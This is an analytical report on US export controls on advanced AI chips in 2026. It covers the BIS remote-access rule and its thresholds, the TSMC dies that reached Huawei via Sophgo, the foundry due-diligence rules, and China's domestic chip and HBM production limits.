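Chinese law is harder to get around. A company generally has to pass a government security assessment before it sends abroad personal data on more than 1 million people in a year, or any data that officials class as important. Text from the public internet raises few such problems, so a company can run the first and largest stage of a model's training in Johor. Records of Chinese users' conversations with a chatbot, which developers value for improving a model later, are harder to send abroad. Serving Chinese users from Johor would also send each of their questions abroad. ByteDance has less difficulty than most because TikTok's users are outside China.

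Renters also depend on the operator's supply of chips from Nvidia. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in early November 2026, before the new rule, Nvidia told data centre customers that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from outside China. *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* (Singh) instead describes a refusal to supply anyone who rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. Under either version, an operator could still do a lot of business with Chinese customers if it found enough other customers.

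### The 12 million TPP threshold

BIS released the rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on November 19. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale takes the announcement's wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

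The central clause requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that it gives, or will give, certain customers access to more than 12 million TPP. The customers in question are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. "Aggregate TPP" is simply the TPP of all the chips added together. For the H100, with the slightly more exact figure of 15,832 for each chip:

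12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

An operator can therefore give Chinese customers access to up to 757 H100s or 333 B200s without a licence. Indosat's 32 racks have a TPP of about 83 million, seven times the threshold, and the 500 racks ByteDance plans would have more than a hundred times the threshold. The Diffusion Rule was looser in this respect, letting a buyer receive 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s.

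A small rental can still be useful. DeepSeek needed about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. With 757 chips, it could have finished in about five months instead of two. But a company that wants to compete with the best models of late 2026 needs much more computing power.

To stop companies from avoiding the threshold by splitting a large rental into several small ones, the rule adds up the computing power at "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites with networks that let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. A digital connection is enough, however far apart the sites are. An operator serving Chinese customers with 500 H100s in Johor and another 500 in Bangkok would need a licence if it ran the two sites as one system.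 A Chinese company that rented 500 from each of two unrelated operators would probably not trigger the requirement, although it might if it linked the two sets of chips itself.

Operators cannot avoid the rule by renting their chips to an intermediary. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also applies when someone else uses the chips to train or supply models for a Chinese company. A Singapore firm that rented 1,000 H100s and trained a model ordered by ByteDance would count as serving ByteDance.

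The rule does not ban these rentals outright, because BIS reviews applications case by case. How many continue will depend on officials' decisions, as it did with the H200.

### Knowing the customer's customers

Nvidia or a server maker needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which the regulations define to include awareness that the use is highly probable. To show that it lacks knowledge, a supplier should obtain the results of the data centre's own customer checks, which must cover who owns or controls each customer, directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use until the supplier resolves the doubt.

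Suppliers used to be safer if they asked few questions, which made diversion easy, but under the new rule they are safer if they can prove that they asked. Many operators will struggle to answer. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry had no details of operators' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, pointed out that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some rent out only floor space, power and cooling, and may not know who ultimately uses the machines.

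The obligation continues after delivery. An operator that bought its chips for Malaysian banks and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company then needs a licence, even though no chip has moved, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country. Suppliers that sell chips without a licence have to tell buyers about this condition.

### The deadline of February 17, 2027

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a licence, which gives them until February 17, 2027. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", in the words of the rule. (Chips already on their way when the rule came out have a separate grace period of 30 days.)

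This clause is one of the weakest in the rule. WilmerHale notes that the text does not identify which prohibition the operator would be violating or define "significant", though BIS seems to mean the 12 million threshold. The threat of future restrictions will worry an operator that wants to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips. An operator has less to lose if it already has all the chips it needs and a Chinese tenant with several years left on its contract, although BIS could still put it on the trade blacklist.

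The deadline also appears to override the May 2026 allowance for Chinese subsidiaries with large data centres of their own, because their chips serve a company with a Chinese parent, as rented chips do.

### Recommender systems

No licence is needed if the data centre provides computing power only for a "commercial recommender system" and the exporter reports this to BIS. Such systems choose which videos, products or posts to show each user. ByteDance benefits because TikTok depends on one, and Chinese online shops with customers abroad can also use the exemption.

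Under the definition, the system's only purpose and only use must be ranking, filtering or suggesting commercial content, and it must not generate anything new. A cluster that recommends videos by day and trains a chatbot at night would not qualify. But the same chips can do both jobs, and the two are hard to tell apart from the outside. BIS will have to rely largely on what operators report unless it gains a way to examine the computing work directly.

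### Licences for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them or why. BIS says these countries have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion and that it may add others. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in these countries without a licence if the supplier files monthly reports.

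It is easy to confuse this exception with permission to serve Chinese customers. The control on remote access has no exception for American operators. For a data centre in Malaysia with advanced Nvidia chips, the two requirements combine as follows:

| Operator | Customers | Licence because of the country | Licence because of remote access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian | Malaysian | Yes | No |
| Malaysian | Chinese, using 1,000 H100s | Yes | Yes |
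| American | American | No, with monthly reports | No |
| American | Chinese, using 1,000 H100s | No, with monthly reports | Yes |

Oracle can therefore keep importing chips to Johor but needs a licence to keep renting large numbers of them to ByteDance. Its Malaysian competitors need a licence even if they have no Chinese customers. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect demand to shift towards American customers and operators without links to China, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, as The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports.

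The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, and it tightens the checks on foundries that make chips for Chinese designers.

### Data centres in the United States

The new controls apply to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. A chip in a Texas data centre has not left the United States, so the rule does not cover it, and a Chinese company may still rent it. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, adds that Chinese companies may also build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* also list this among the remaining gaps, along with drafting errors they attribute to haste.

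American authorities can inspect a site in Texas, and could cut off a tenant there far more easily than one in Johor. A Chinese developer might therefore hesitate to put its most valuable work in Texas, but the computing power would be just as useful for as long as the developer had access to it.

### Doubts about BIS's authority

BIS has a plausible legal theory for most of the rule. The chips remain under US export law wherever they go, and the law has long covered changes in what a controlled item is used for. On this view, BIS is regulating the chip, so it doesn't need to regulate the rental.

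WilmerHale doubts that this is enough. BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. It had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to cover remote access. This suggests that BIS did not already have that power. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026. The Senate has not voted on it, and the bill will lapse if it does not do so before the present Congress ends in early January 2027. Nvidia has warned its customers that the bill would expose cloud companies and their clients to legal action.

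BIS also now reads the "for an entity" wording of October 2023 as covering any data centre in which a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. On that reading, some operators have been breaking the law for three years, and BIS says that they should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "contestable". The rule's own text makes them harder to defend. As quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), it describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the existing controls did not fully cover remote access.

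Even if the legal argument is weak, it could have a considerable practical effect, because a company that disagrees will find it hard to get a ruling. The 2018 Act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies. An operator must either report itself, admitting to a violation that may never have existed, or stay silent and risk a penalty and the loss of its chip supply.

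### Effects on suppliers and on Nvidia's sales

Suppliers soon went further than the rule requires. Singh, citing CNBC, reports that companies selling Nvidia's chips told specialist cloud firms to drop their Chinese customers if they wanted to keep buying. The rule would let those firms rent out up to 757 H100s, but a seller who has to prove a lack of knowledge has little reason to check whether a customer is above or below that limit.

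Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries. They add that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and that banks had put loans for related projects on hold. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of their article, reports that the firm counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. It also says that Chinese developers may move their training back to China and run finished models abroad. This implies that they have been training abroad, which is further evidence that distance did not stop them.

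The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, or about $430 billion a year at that rate, so the forecast loss would be 10% to 14%. Colette Kress replied on the November earnings call that the rule would not affect total revenue, because Nvidia has more orders for its advanced chips than it can fill.

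Both could be right, because Jefferies estimated what customers connected with China would have bought, and Kress expects others to buy those chips instead. As long as TSMC's capacity and the supply of memory limit how many chips Nvidia can make, a server that does not go to Johor will be sold in Texas or Tokyo for about the same price. Within days of the rule, sellers were looking for new buyers for chips meant for Chinese tenants. If demand for AI chips weakens in 2027, the lost customers will be harder to replace.

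### Beijing's response

China's Ministry of Commerce objected on November 17, the day after BIS put the rule on public display. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes the ministry's complaint that the United States had interfered in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. The ministry called for talks and threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted. The Foreign Ministry promised "necessary measures" the same day, also without giving details.

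This position is strange for a government that was keeping about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong at the time, but rentals suited it better than imports. They gave Chinese developers the newest chips for training and left most of the market inside China to domestic chipmakers. Investors seem to have expected the rule to hurt the developers and help the chipmakers. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* reports that shares in the AI companies MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6% at one point, while SMIC's rose by as much as 9%.

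China could retaliate strongly by restricting its exports of rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets. NDTV Profit describes a tacit bargain in which the United States held back new technology restrictions and China kept exporting these metals. Restricting them would endanger the 2025 trade truce, which lowered very high tariffs on both sides. The truce expires in January 2027, a few weeks before operators must have their licences, so the two governments may well negotiate the rule and the tariffs together.

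## The dies TSMC made for Huawei and the checks that followed

Huawei designs its own AI chips, the Ascend series, but TSMC made many of the dies inside them, although US law had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. The orders came from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that denies any dealings with Huawei. Estimates of the total range from over 2 million to over 2.9 million dies, enough for roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million units of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025.

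### From the cut-off in 2020 to the discovery in 2024

Huawei was one of TSMC's biggest customers until 2020. TSMC made Huawei's phone processors and the first Ascend 910, which came out in 2019. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign foundries made to Huawei's designs, with a 120-day grace period for work in progress. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after that and stopped deliveries in mid-September. In August BIS extended the rule again to cover chips designed by other companies if Huawei was a party to the sale.

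That left SMIC, and many analysts assumed it made the next version, the Ascend 910B. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC die in a 910B. TSMC reported the matter to the US Commerce Department. According to Reuters, the die matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, which has links to Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining machines. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo.

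TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 and was cooperating with the authorities. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, and had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove it. Huawei said TSMC had made no chips for it since the 2020 rule took effect. Leftover stock from before the cut-off could explain a TSMC die in a Huawei chip, but not a match with Sophgo's order. TSMC may have honestly reported what it knew. Sophgo's denial is much harder to reconcile with the match, though no court has tested it.

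In November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips of 7 nanometres or below to Chinese customers, Reuters reported. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to its trade blacklist, 14 of them under China and two under Singapore.

### How many Ascend chips the dies allow

CSIS reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies, a figure it attributed to government officials, and that Huawei had all of them. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), puts the number above 2.9 million. Both figures are minimums, so they don't contradict each other. Neither source published the order records behind its count, and it is unclear whether both left out faulty dies.

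A 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two. CSIS's industry sources said that about 75% of 910Cs survived advanced packaging. The number of finished 910Cs is therefore:

910Cs = dies ÷ 2 × 0.75

| Dies from TSMC | If all went into 910Bs, before packaging losses | If all went into 910Cs, after packaging losses | H100-equivalents of those 910Cs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 million | 2.0 million | 750,000 | 570,000 |
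| 2.9 million | 2.9 million | 1,090,000 | 830,000 |

The last column counts each 910C as 0.76 of an H100, based on its specifications. Even the lower figure is well above the 378,000 H100-equivalents of all the A800s, H800s and H20s that Nvidia sold in China. These figures are upper limits for each count of dies, because Huawei also needed enough high-bandwidth memory to finish the chips.

Huawei's shipments give a rough idea of how many dies it needed. Patel and colleagues counted 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and expected 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. If a quarter of the 910Cs failed in packaging, those two years of shipments needed between 2.4 million and 2.8 million dies, depending on how many of the 2024 chips were 910Cs. A stock of 2.9 million TSMC dies would have covered all of them, but with a stock of 2 million, SMIC would have had to make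 at least 400,000. These figures are consistent with McGuire's suggestion that TSMC may have made most or even all of the dies, although Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was using dies from both foundries and that the TSMC stock would last until about mid-2026.

The orders were also large by TSMC's standards. Each die measures about 665 square millimetres, so around 80 fit on a wafer. Making 2 million to 2.9 million working dies therefore took at least 25,000 to 36,000 wafers, compared with at least 25,000 for the H20s. But TSMC made the Ascend dies on its 7-nanometre lines, so they did not take capacity from the H100, which needs a newer process.

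### A possible fine of $1 billion

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. US export law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion fine would require sales of at least $500 million. Across 2.9 million dies, that is about $170 each, a plausible price for a large 7-nanometre die.

BIS could fine TSMC even if TSMC showed that Sophgo had deceived it, because civil penalties don't require a company to have known it was breaking the rules. BIS is usually more lenient with companies that didn't know, especially if they report the problem themselves.

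Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the Reuters report in a July 17, 2026 letter to BIS but mentioned no fine or settlement (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). This is only weak evidence that the case was still open, because the letter is about BIS's rules, not TSMC's conduct. BIS normally has five years from a violation to bring a case, so for the last deliveries to Sophgo it would have until late 2029.

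### The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025

Until 2025, foundries relied heavily on customers to tell them how a chip would perform. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had issued a warning sign that a foundry should investigate if a product would have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS later found two problems with this test. A chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed the legal limits, and a customer can have a packaging company combine modest-looking dies into a more powerful product.

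The rule that BIS issued on January 16, 2025, reversed the burden of proof. It applies to any logic chip (one that computes, as opposed to memory) from a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with transistors that are not flat. When a foundry or packaging company wants to ship such a chip, it must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip. It can rebut the presumption in three ways:

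1. The designer is one that BIS has approved, or one that counts as "authorised" under the rule.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packaging company on BIS's approved list does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS chose measures that a foundry can check for itself. A foundry knows which process it used and how large the die is, and the rule estimates the transistor count from those two facts:

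estimated transistors = highest density the process allows × die area

TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits roughly 90 million transistors on a square millimetre, so an Ascend die of 665 square millimetres holds about 60 billion, twice the limit. A 910C with two dies would have four times the limit. If the rule had existed when Sophgo placed its orders, TSMC would have had to treat the dies as controlled, whatever Sophgo said about them.

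The transistor count is a less reliable test for small chips. A chip with a fifth of the H100's area and processing blocks would have about 16 billion transistors and easily pass that test. Its TPP would be about 3,200, and its performance density would be about 19, well above the limit of 1.6 for chips in that TPP range. The chip would still be controlled by law, but the foundry would have rebutted the presumption and would again be relying on the designer's word. A customer could then wire several of these chips together.

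### Approved and authorised designers

BIS's first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Taiwan's MediaTek. The list of approved packaging companies had 24, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Amkor. Approval removes only the presumption that a chip is restricted. TSMC can accept Nvidia's own figures for a chip's performance, but Nvidia still needs a licence to send an H100 to China.

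A company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo cannot get onto either list. BIS reasoned that the company's government could heavily pressure it to mislead a foundry.

Authorised designers are a much larger group. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of several dozen countries that the United States trusts on export controls, and their ultimate parent must not be in an embargoed country. They must also agree to let the foundry report on them to BIS every quarter. The foundry fills in a form about whether the customer is a genuine business, whether anyone involved is on a US blacklist, and whether there are warning signs, such as a freight company as the final destination or a customer who seems to be paying too much.

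The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant this status to be temporary. After April 13, 2026, designers were to keep it for only 180 days from the date they applied for approval. Shortly before the April date, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to December 31, giving companies more time to apply and officials more time to decide. BIS expected the delay to add about 20 approved designers.

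### A presumption without a licence requirement

The foundry rule required TSMC to treat certain chips as controlled, and the AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to ship controlled chips to any country. After the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, only the older licence requirements remained, chiefly for China and for companies with a Chinese parent. TSMC apparently needed no licence to ship a controlled chip to a company in Singapore or Malaysia that had no visible connection with China.

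A year later, in June 2026, a group of lawmakers urged BIS to tighten the rules for foundries that supply the overseas units of Chinese companies, according to Reuters. Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote in July that BIS had returned the country to "the very circumstances that allowed Huawei to divert millions of AI chips". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had testified three days earlier that supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would break US rules, but Warren complained that he had not confirmed whether BIS was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement.

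Warren also suspected that BIS had prepared guidance on the problem and then dropped it. BIS's May 31 guidance covered sales of finished AI chips to Chinese subsidiaries and did not mention foundries. On June 17 it published answers to frequently asked questions in a file whose name began with "fdd-faqs", apparently short for "foundry due diligence", but the text did not discuss that rule either. BIS later renamed the file. Warren asked BIS to provide every draft, its letters to foundries, its licensing records and the quarterly reports on authorised designers by August 7.

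The gap was narrower than Warren's comparison suggests. Sophgo was a Chinese company, so TSMC already needed a licence to supply it with controlled AI chips. TSMC failed to recognise the dies as controlled, and the presumption fixed that problem with or without the AI Diffusion Rule. Not enforcing the rule mattered for schemes in which the front company is outside China and hides its owners. Kessler was right that such a scheme would also be illegal, but a foundry can refuse to supply a front company only if it recognises it as one. A worldwide licence requirement would have sent the order to BIS for review even if the foundry suspected nothing.

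### What BIS changed in November 2026

The remote access rule of November 19, 2026, repaired the foundry rule in two ways. One was to remove, for certain designers, the second and third rebuttals, which both rely on transistor counts. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the change affects designers with a location or an ultimate parent in either of two groups of countries. The first is countries that BIS already treats as a concern for national security, missile technology or arms embargoes, including China and Russia. The second is Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

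The rule also created a licence requirement that no longer depends on the AI Diffusion Rule. If a chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised, a foundry or packaging company now needs a licence to ship any chip that is, or that it must presume to be, a controlled data-centre chip. The requirement applies to every destination, including a packaging plant near the foundry.

| Designer | Chip | Before November 2026 | Since November 2026 |
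|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (approved) | Any | No presumption | No presumption |
| Japanese start-up (authorised) | 60 billion transistors | No presumption | No presumption |
| Singapore start-up (neither) | 20 billion transistors | Foundry or packager could attest to the count | Licence for any destination |
| Chinese phone maker (neither) | 20 billion transistors | Foundry or packager could attest to the count | Licence for any destination |

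The Singapore company can apply for approval. The Chinese one can't, so it depends entirely on licences.

*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean technology newspaper, describes the scheme BIS wanted to prevent. A Chinese investor sets up a disguised company in Southeast Asia, splits an AI design into parts that each stay below the transistor limit, and has a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. The chip with a fifth of an H100's power shows that this could work in theory. The change also hurts honest companies, because small designers without approval had relied most on the transistor count. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, and 이 expects them and Samsung's foundry to lose business.

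Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says Israeli designers cannot become authorised because Israel is outside the trusted groups of countries, so those that design advanced chips and had not already won approval face immediate disruption. The National Law Review (2026) advises foundries to recheck all their design customers, because a designer's location and its ultimate parent's home country now count separately. A firm in Singapore with a European parent could therefore lose the transistor-count routes, and so could a firm in Europe with a Chinese parent.

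### Other Chinese designers at TSMC and Samsung

Other Chinese designers of AI chips besides Huawei also used foreign foundries. Samsung made the first Kunlun AI chip for Baidu, the Chinese search company, on a 14-nanometre process. TSMC made the BR100, a 7-nanometre AI chip, for the Shanghai start-up Biren, but reportedly suspended that work in October 2022, when the first US controls on AI chips appeared. A year later BIS blacklisted 13 Chinese companies involved in designing such chips, including Biren and its rival Moore Threads. From then on a foundry needed a licence to make advanced chips for them, even if those chips were below the performance limits.

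Phone makers kept their access to TSMC. Patel and colleagues reported in September 2025 that Xiaomi and Oppo had TSMC make their own phone processors. Xiaomi's first high-end processor has 19 billion transistors, well below the limit of 30 billion, so TSMC could rebut the presumption by attesting to the count. Chinese designers have not been able to use that route since November 2026. Read literally, the new rule requires a licence for an ordinary phone chip, and BIS will have to decide whether to grant such licences routinely.

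Patel and colleagues argue that this access indirectly helped China's AI industry, because SMIC could give more of its advanced capacity to Ascend dies if TSMC made other companies' phone chips. The effect is probably small. If Xiaomi lost access to TSMC, it would have little reason to turn to SMIC, whose process is several generations older. It could instead buy finished processors from Qualcomm or MediaTek, as it has for years, and TSMC makes those processors too.

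In the same article, Patel and colleagues make the more serious claim that Huawei still uses TSMC through shell companies. They believe TSMC has made switches for Huawei's AI servers and also a data-centre processor, the Kunpeng 930, on its 5-nanometre process, which is more advanced than anything SMIC could offer. They do not describe physical evidence comparable to the die that TechInsights found in 2024. If they are right, the sales broke US law, because Huawei's blacklisting covers far more than AI chips. A rule focused on AI chips would also have left Huawei able to buy the other parts of an AI system, and so to keep more of SMIC's capacity for Ascend dies.

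### What a foundry can know about its customer

TSMC's distance from the final user is a good defence when smugglers divert an Nvidia server, but a weaker one in the Sophgo case, because TSMC dealt directly with the company that placed the order.

A foundry has a chip's complete layout, but BIS accepts that this is of limited help. A contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's design, and even engineers who are allowed to will find it hard to work out the chip's performance from the layout. But recognising a design is easier than judging its performance. TSMC had made the first Ascend 910 and could have compared its layout with that of the chip Sophgo ordered, although Huawei had changed the design since then and the comparison might have shown nothing. After TechInsights found a TSMC die in a 910B, TSMC took a few weeks at most to connect it with Sophgo.

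The foundry also knows how much its customer orders and pays. If the estimates are right, Sophgo bought at least 25,000 wafers of very large dies, probably for several hundred million dollars. Few companies need millions of large AI dies, and those that do normally have a visible product and customers who talk about it. TSMC could have asked where the finished chips were on sale, but it had a commercial reason not to, because demand for its 7-nanometre process was weak in 2023.

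Ownership is much harder to check. A foundry can read company registers and ask for documents, but it cannot force a bank to disclose who supplied the money, and it has no intelligence service. It also cannot track a die after a packaging company has handed it to the customer. BIS can get more of this information than any foundry, which is a good argument for approving designers centrally. Central approval works only if officials process applications quickly, and the extension of April 2026 suggests that they were already falling behind.

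Until authorised status expires, a front company could still set up in Taiwan or Japan. If it hid its Chinese owner and agreed to the quarterly reports, it would qualify as authorised, and the transistor limit would not apply to its chips. TSMC would then have to rely almost entirely on the customer's answers on BIS's form. Under the April timetable, a company that applied for approval on the last day of 2026 would keep its authorised status until the end of June 2027.

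## What China can make without foreign foundries

If foreign supply stopped, Chinese AI chip designers would depend on SMIC for most of their processor dies and on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, by far the largest of these designers, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and almost half of that depends on foreign memory. Huawei's biggest problem in 2026 is the shortage of HBM, but SMIC also makes few good dies, and each finished chip is weak.

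### SMIC's wafers

Estimates of how many advanced wafers China can make differ by more than a factor of two. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to reach a capacity of 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these figures conservative. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei's sources put the country's output at less than 20,000 wafers a month in February 2026, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). Patel and colleagues' figures are for capacity rather than output, so some of the gap may come from machines that SMIC has installed but cannot yet run well. The sources may also define "advanced" differently.

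SMIC has little spare capacity. It used 97.3% of its total capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*, although that figure includes its many older lines that make simpler chips. Liang and Li's *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (2026) counts 15 Chinese companies competing for the advanced lines. Production is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC and its packaging partners take about eight months to turn a blank wafer into finished Ascend chips, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). SMIC's engineers therefore wait much longer to learn whether a change has improved the yield.

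Even so, SMIC has got further with old machines than many people expected. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's newest process, N+3. They measured about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's 6-nanometre process, which uses EUV machines. For its finest wiring, SMIC turns each line the machine exposes into four thinner ones by depositing and etching material twice. TSMC needs only two from each line for the same layer. TSMC's newer process, used for Nvidia's Rubin, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre.

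### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

The two dies in an Ascend 910C measure about 665 square millimetres each, and the two in its successor, the Ascend 950, measure about 400 each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the newer dies smaller to improve yield, because it expects the 950 to rely much more on SMIC, whereas TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies.

Defects land more or less at random on a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. The simplest formula for this is:

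yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the average number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. For illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. That gives a D of 0.0026, or about one defect per 384 square millimetres. The table uses the same value for both sizes of Ascend die.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield | Dies per wafer | Working dies | Two-die chips per wafer |
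|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 35% | 143 | 50 | 25 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 18% | 80 | 14 | 7 |

Huawei's 950 has about half the processing power of an H100, while its 910C has 76%. But at these yields, a wafer of 950s provides nearly 13 H100-equivalents, more than twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs, which provides a little over 5.

The real difference is probably smaller. Defects tend to cluster, so some large dies that the formula counts as lost would work, and Huawei can switch off faulty blocks, as Nvidia does. The 70% is also an assumption. Still, the result for the larger die is close to what Tom's Hardware reports for Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, which loses about four in five dies at SMIC.

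Smaller dies also help explain why wafers are not Huawei's tightest limit. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. If each wafer yields 50 working dies and a quarter of the chips are lost in packaging, Huawei would need just under 5,000 wafers a month. That is less than a tenth of the capacity Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC, and about a quarter of the output Nikkei reported.

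### The HBM stockpile

BIS announced its controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, and exporters had until December 31 to comply fully. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China that month alone. They put Samsung's total at 11.4 million stacks and the total from all suppliers at about 13 million. Buyers had known for months that controls were likely, because American officials and the press had discussed them openly.

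A 910C uses eight of these stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. By its count, Huawei then made 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Those chips hold 6.1 million stacks, and Huawei would have used about 7.6 million if it lost a fifth in packaging. At the same loss rate, the remaining 2.8 million would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs in 2026, which would use up the stockpile.

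Smuggling adds an unknown amount to this. Analysts suspect two distributors of Samsung's chips of selling restricted memory to China. Epoch AI used unusual jumps in their revenue to estimate that memory smuggled in 2025 left Huawei with enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips, but calls the estimate highly speculative.

### CXMT's progress

CXMT is a large producer of ordinary memory. It has three factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month and earns about a tenth of global revenue from DRAM, the type of memory that HBM is made of. But Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported in late November 2026 that no Chinese manufacturer could produce HBM in volume.

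The main difficulty is stacking the memory dies. A manufacturer has to thin them, run vertical wires through them and join eight or more on top of each other. A fault in one layer can ruin the stack, so if each of eight layers succeeds 85% of the time, only 27% of the stacks work (0.85⁸).

CXMT's yield for HBM3E is between 20% and 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. In October 2026 the company still planned to begin limited production within two months. In tests its HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3, and one source expected it to cost more than foreign rivals' products. Few manufacturers would start production under those conditions unless their customers were desperate. XMC, another Chinese company, began building a small HBM line in 2024 but has not confirmed any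 production.

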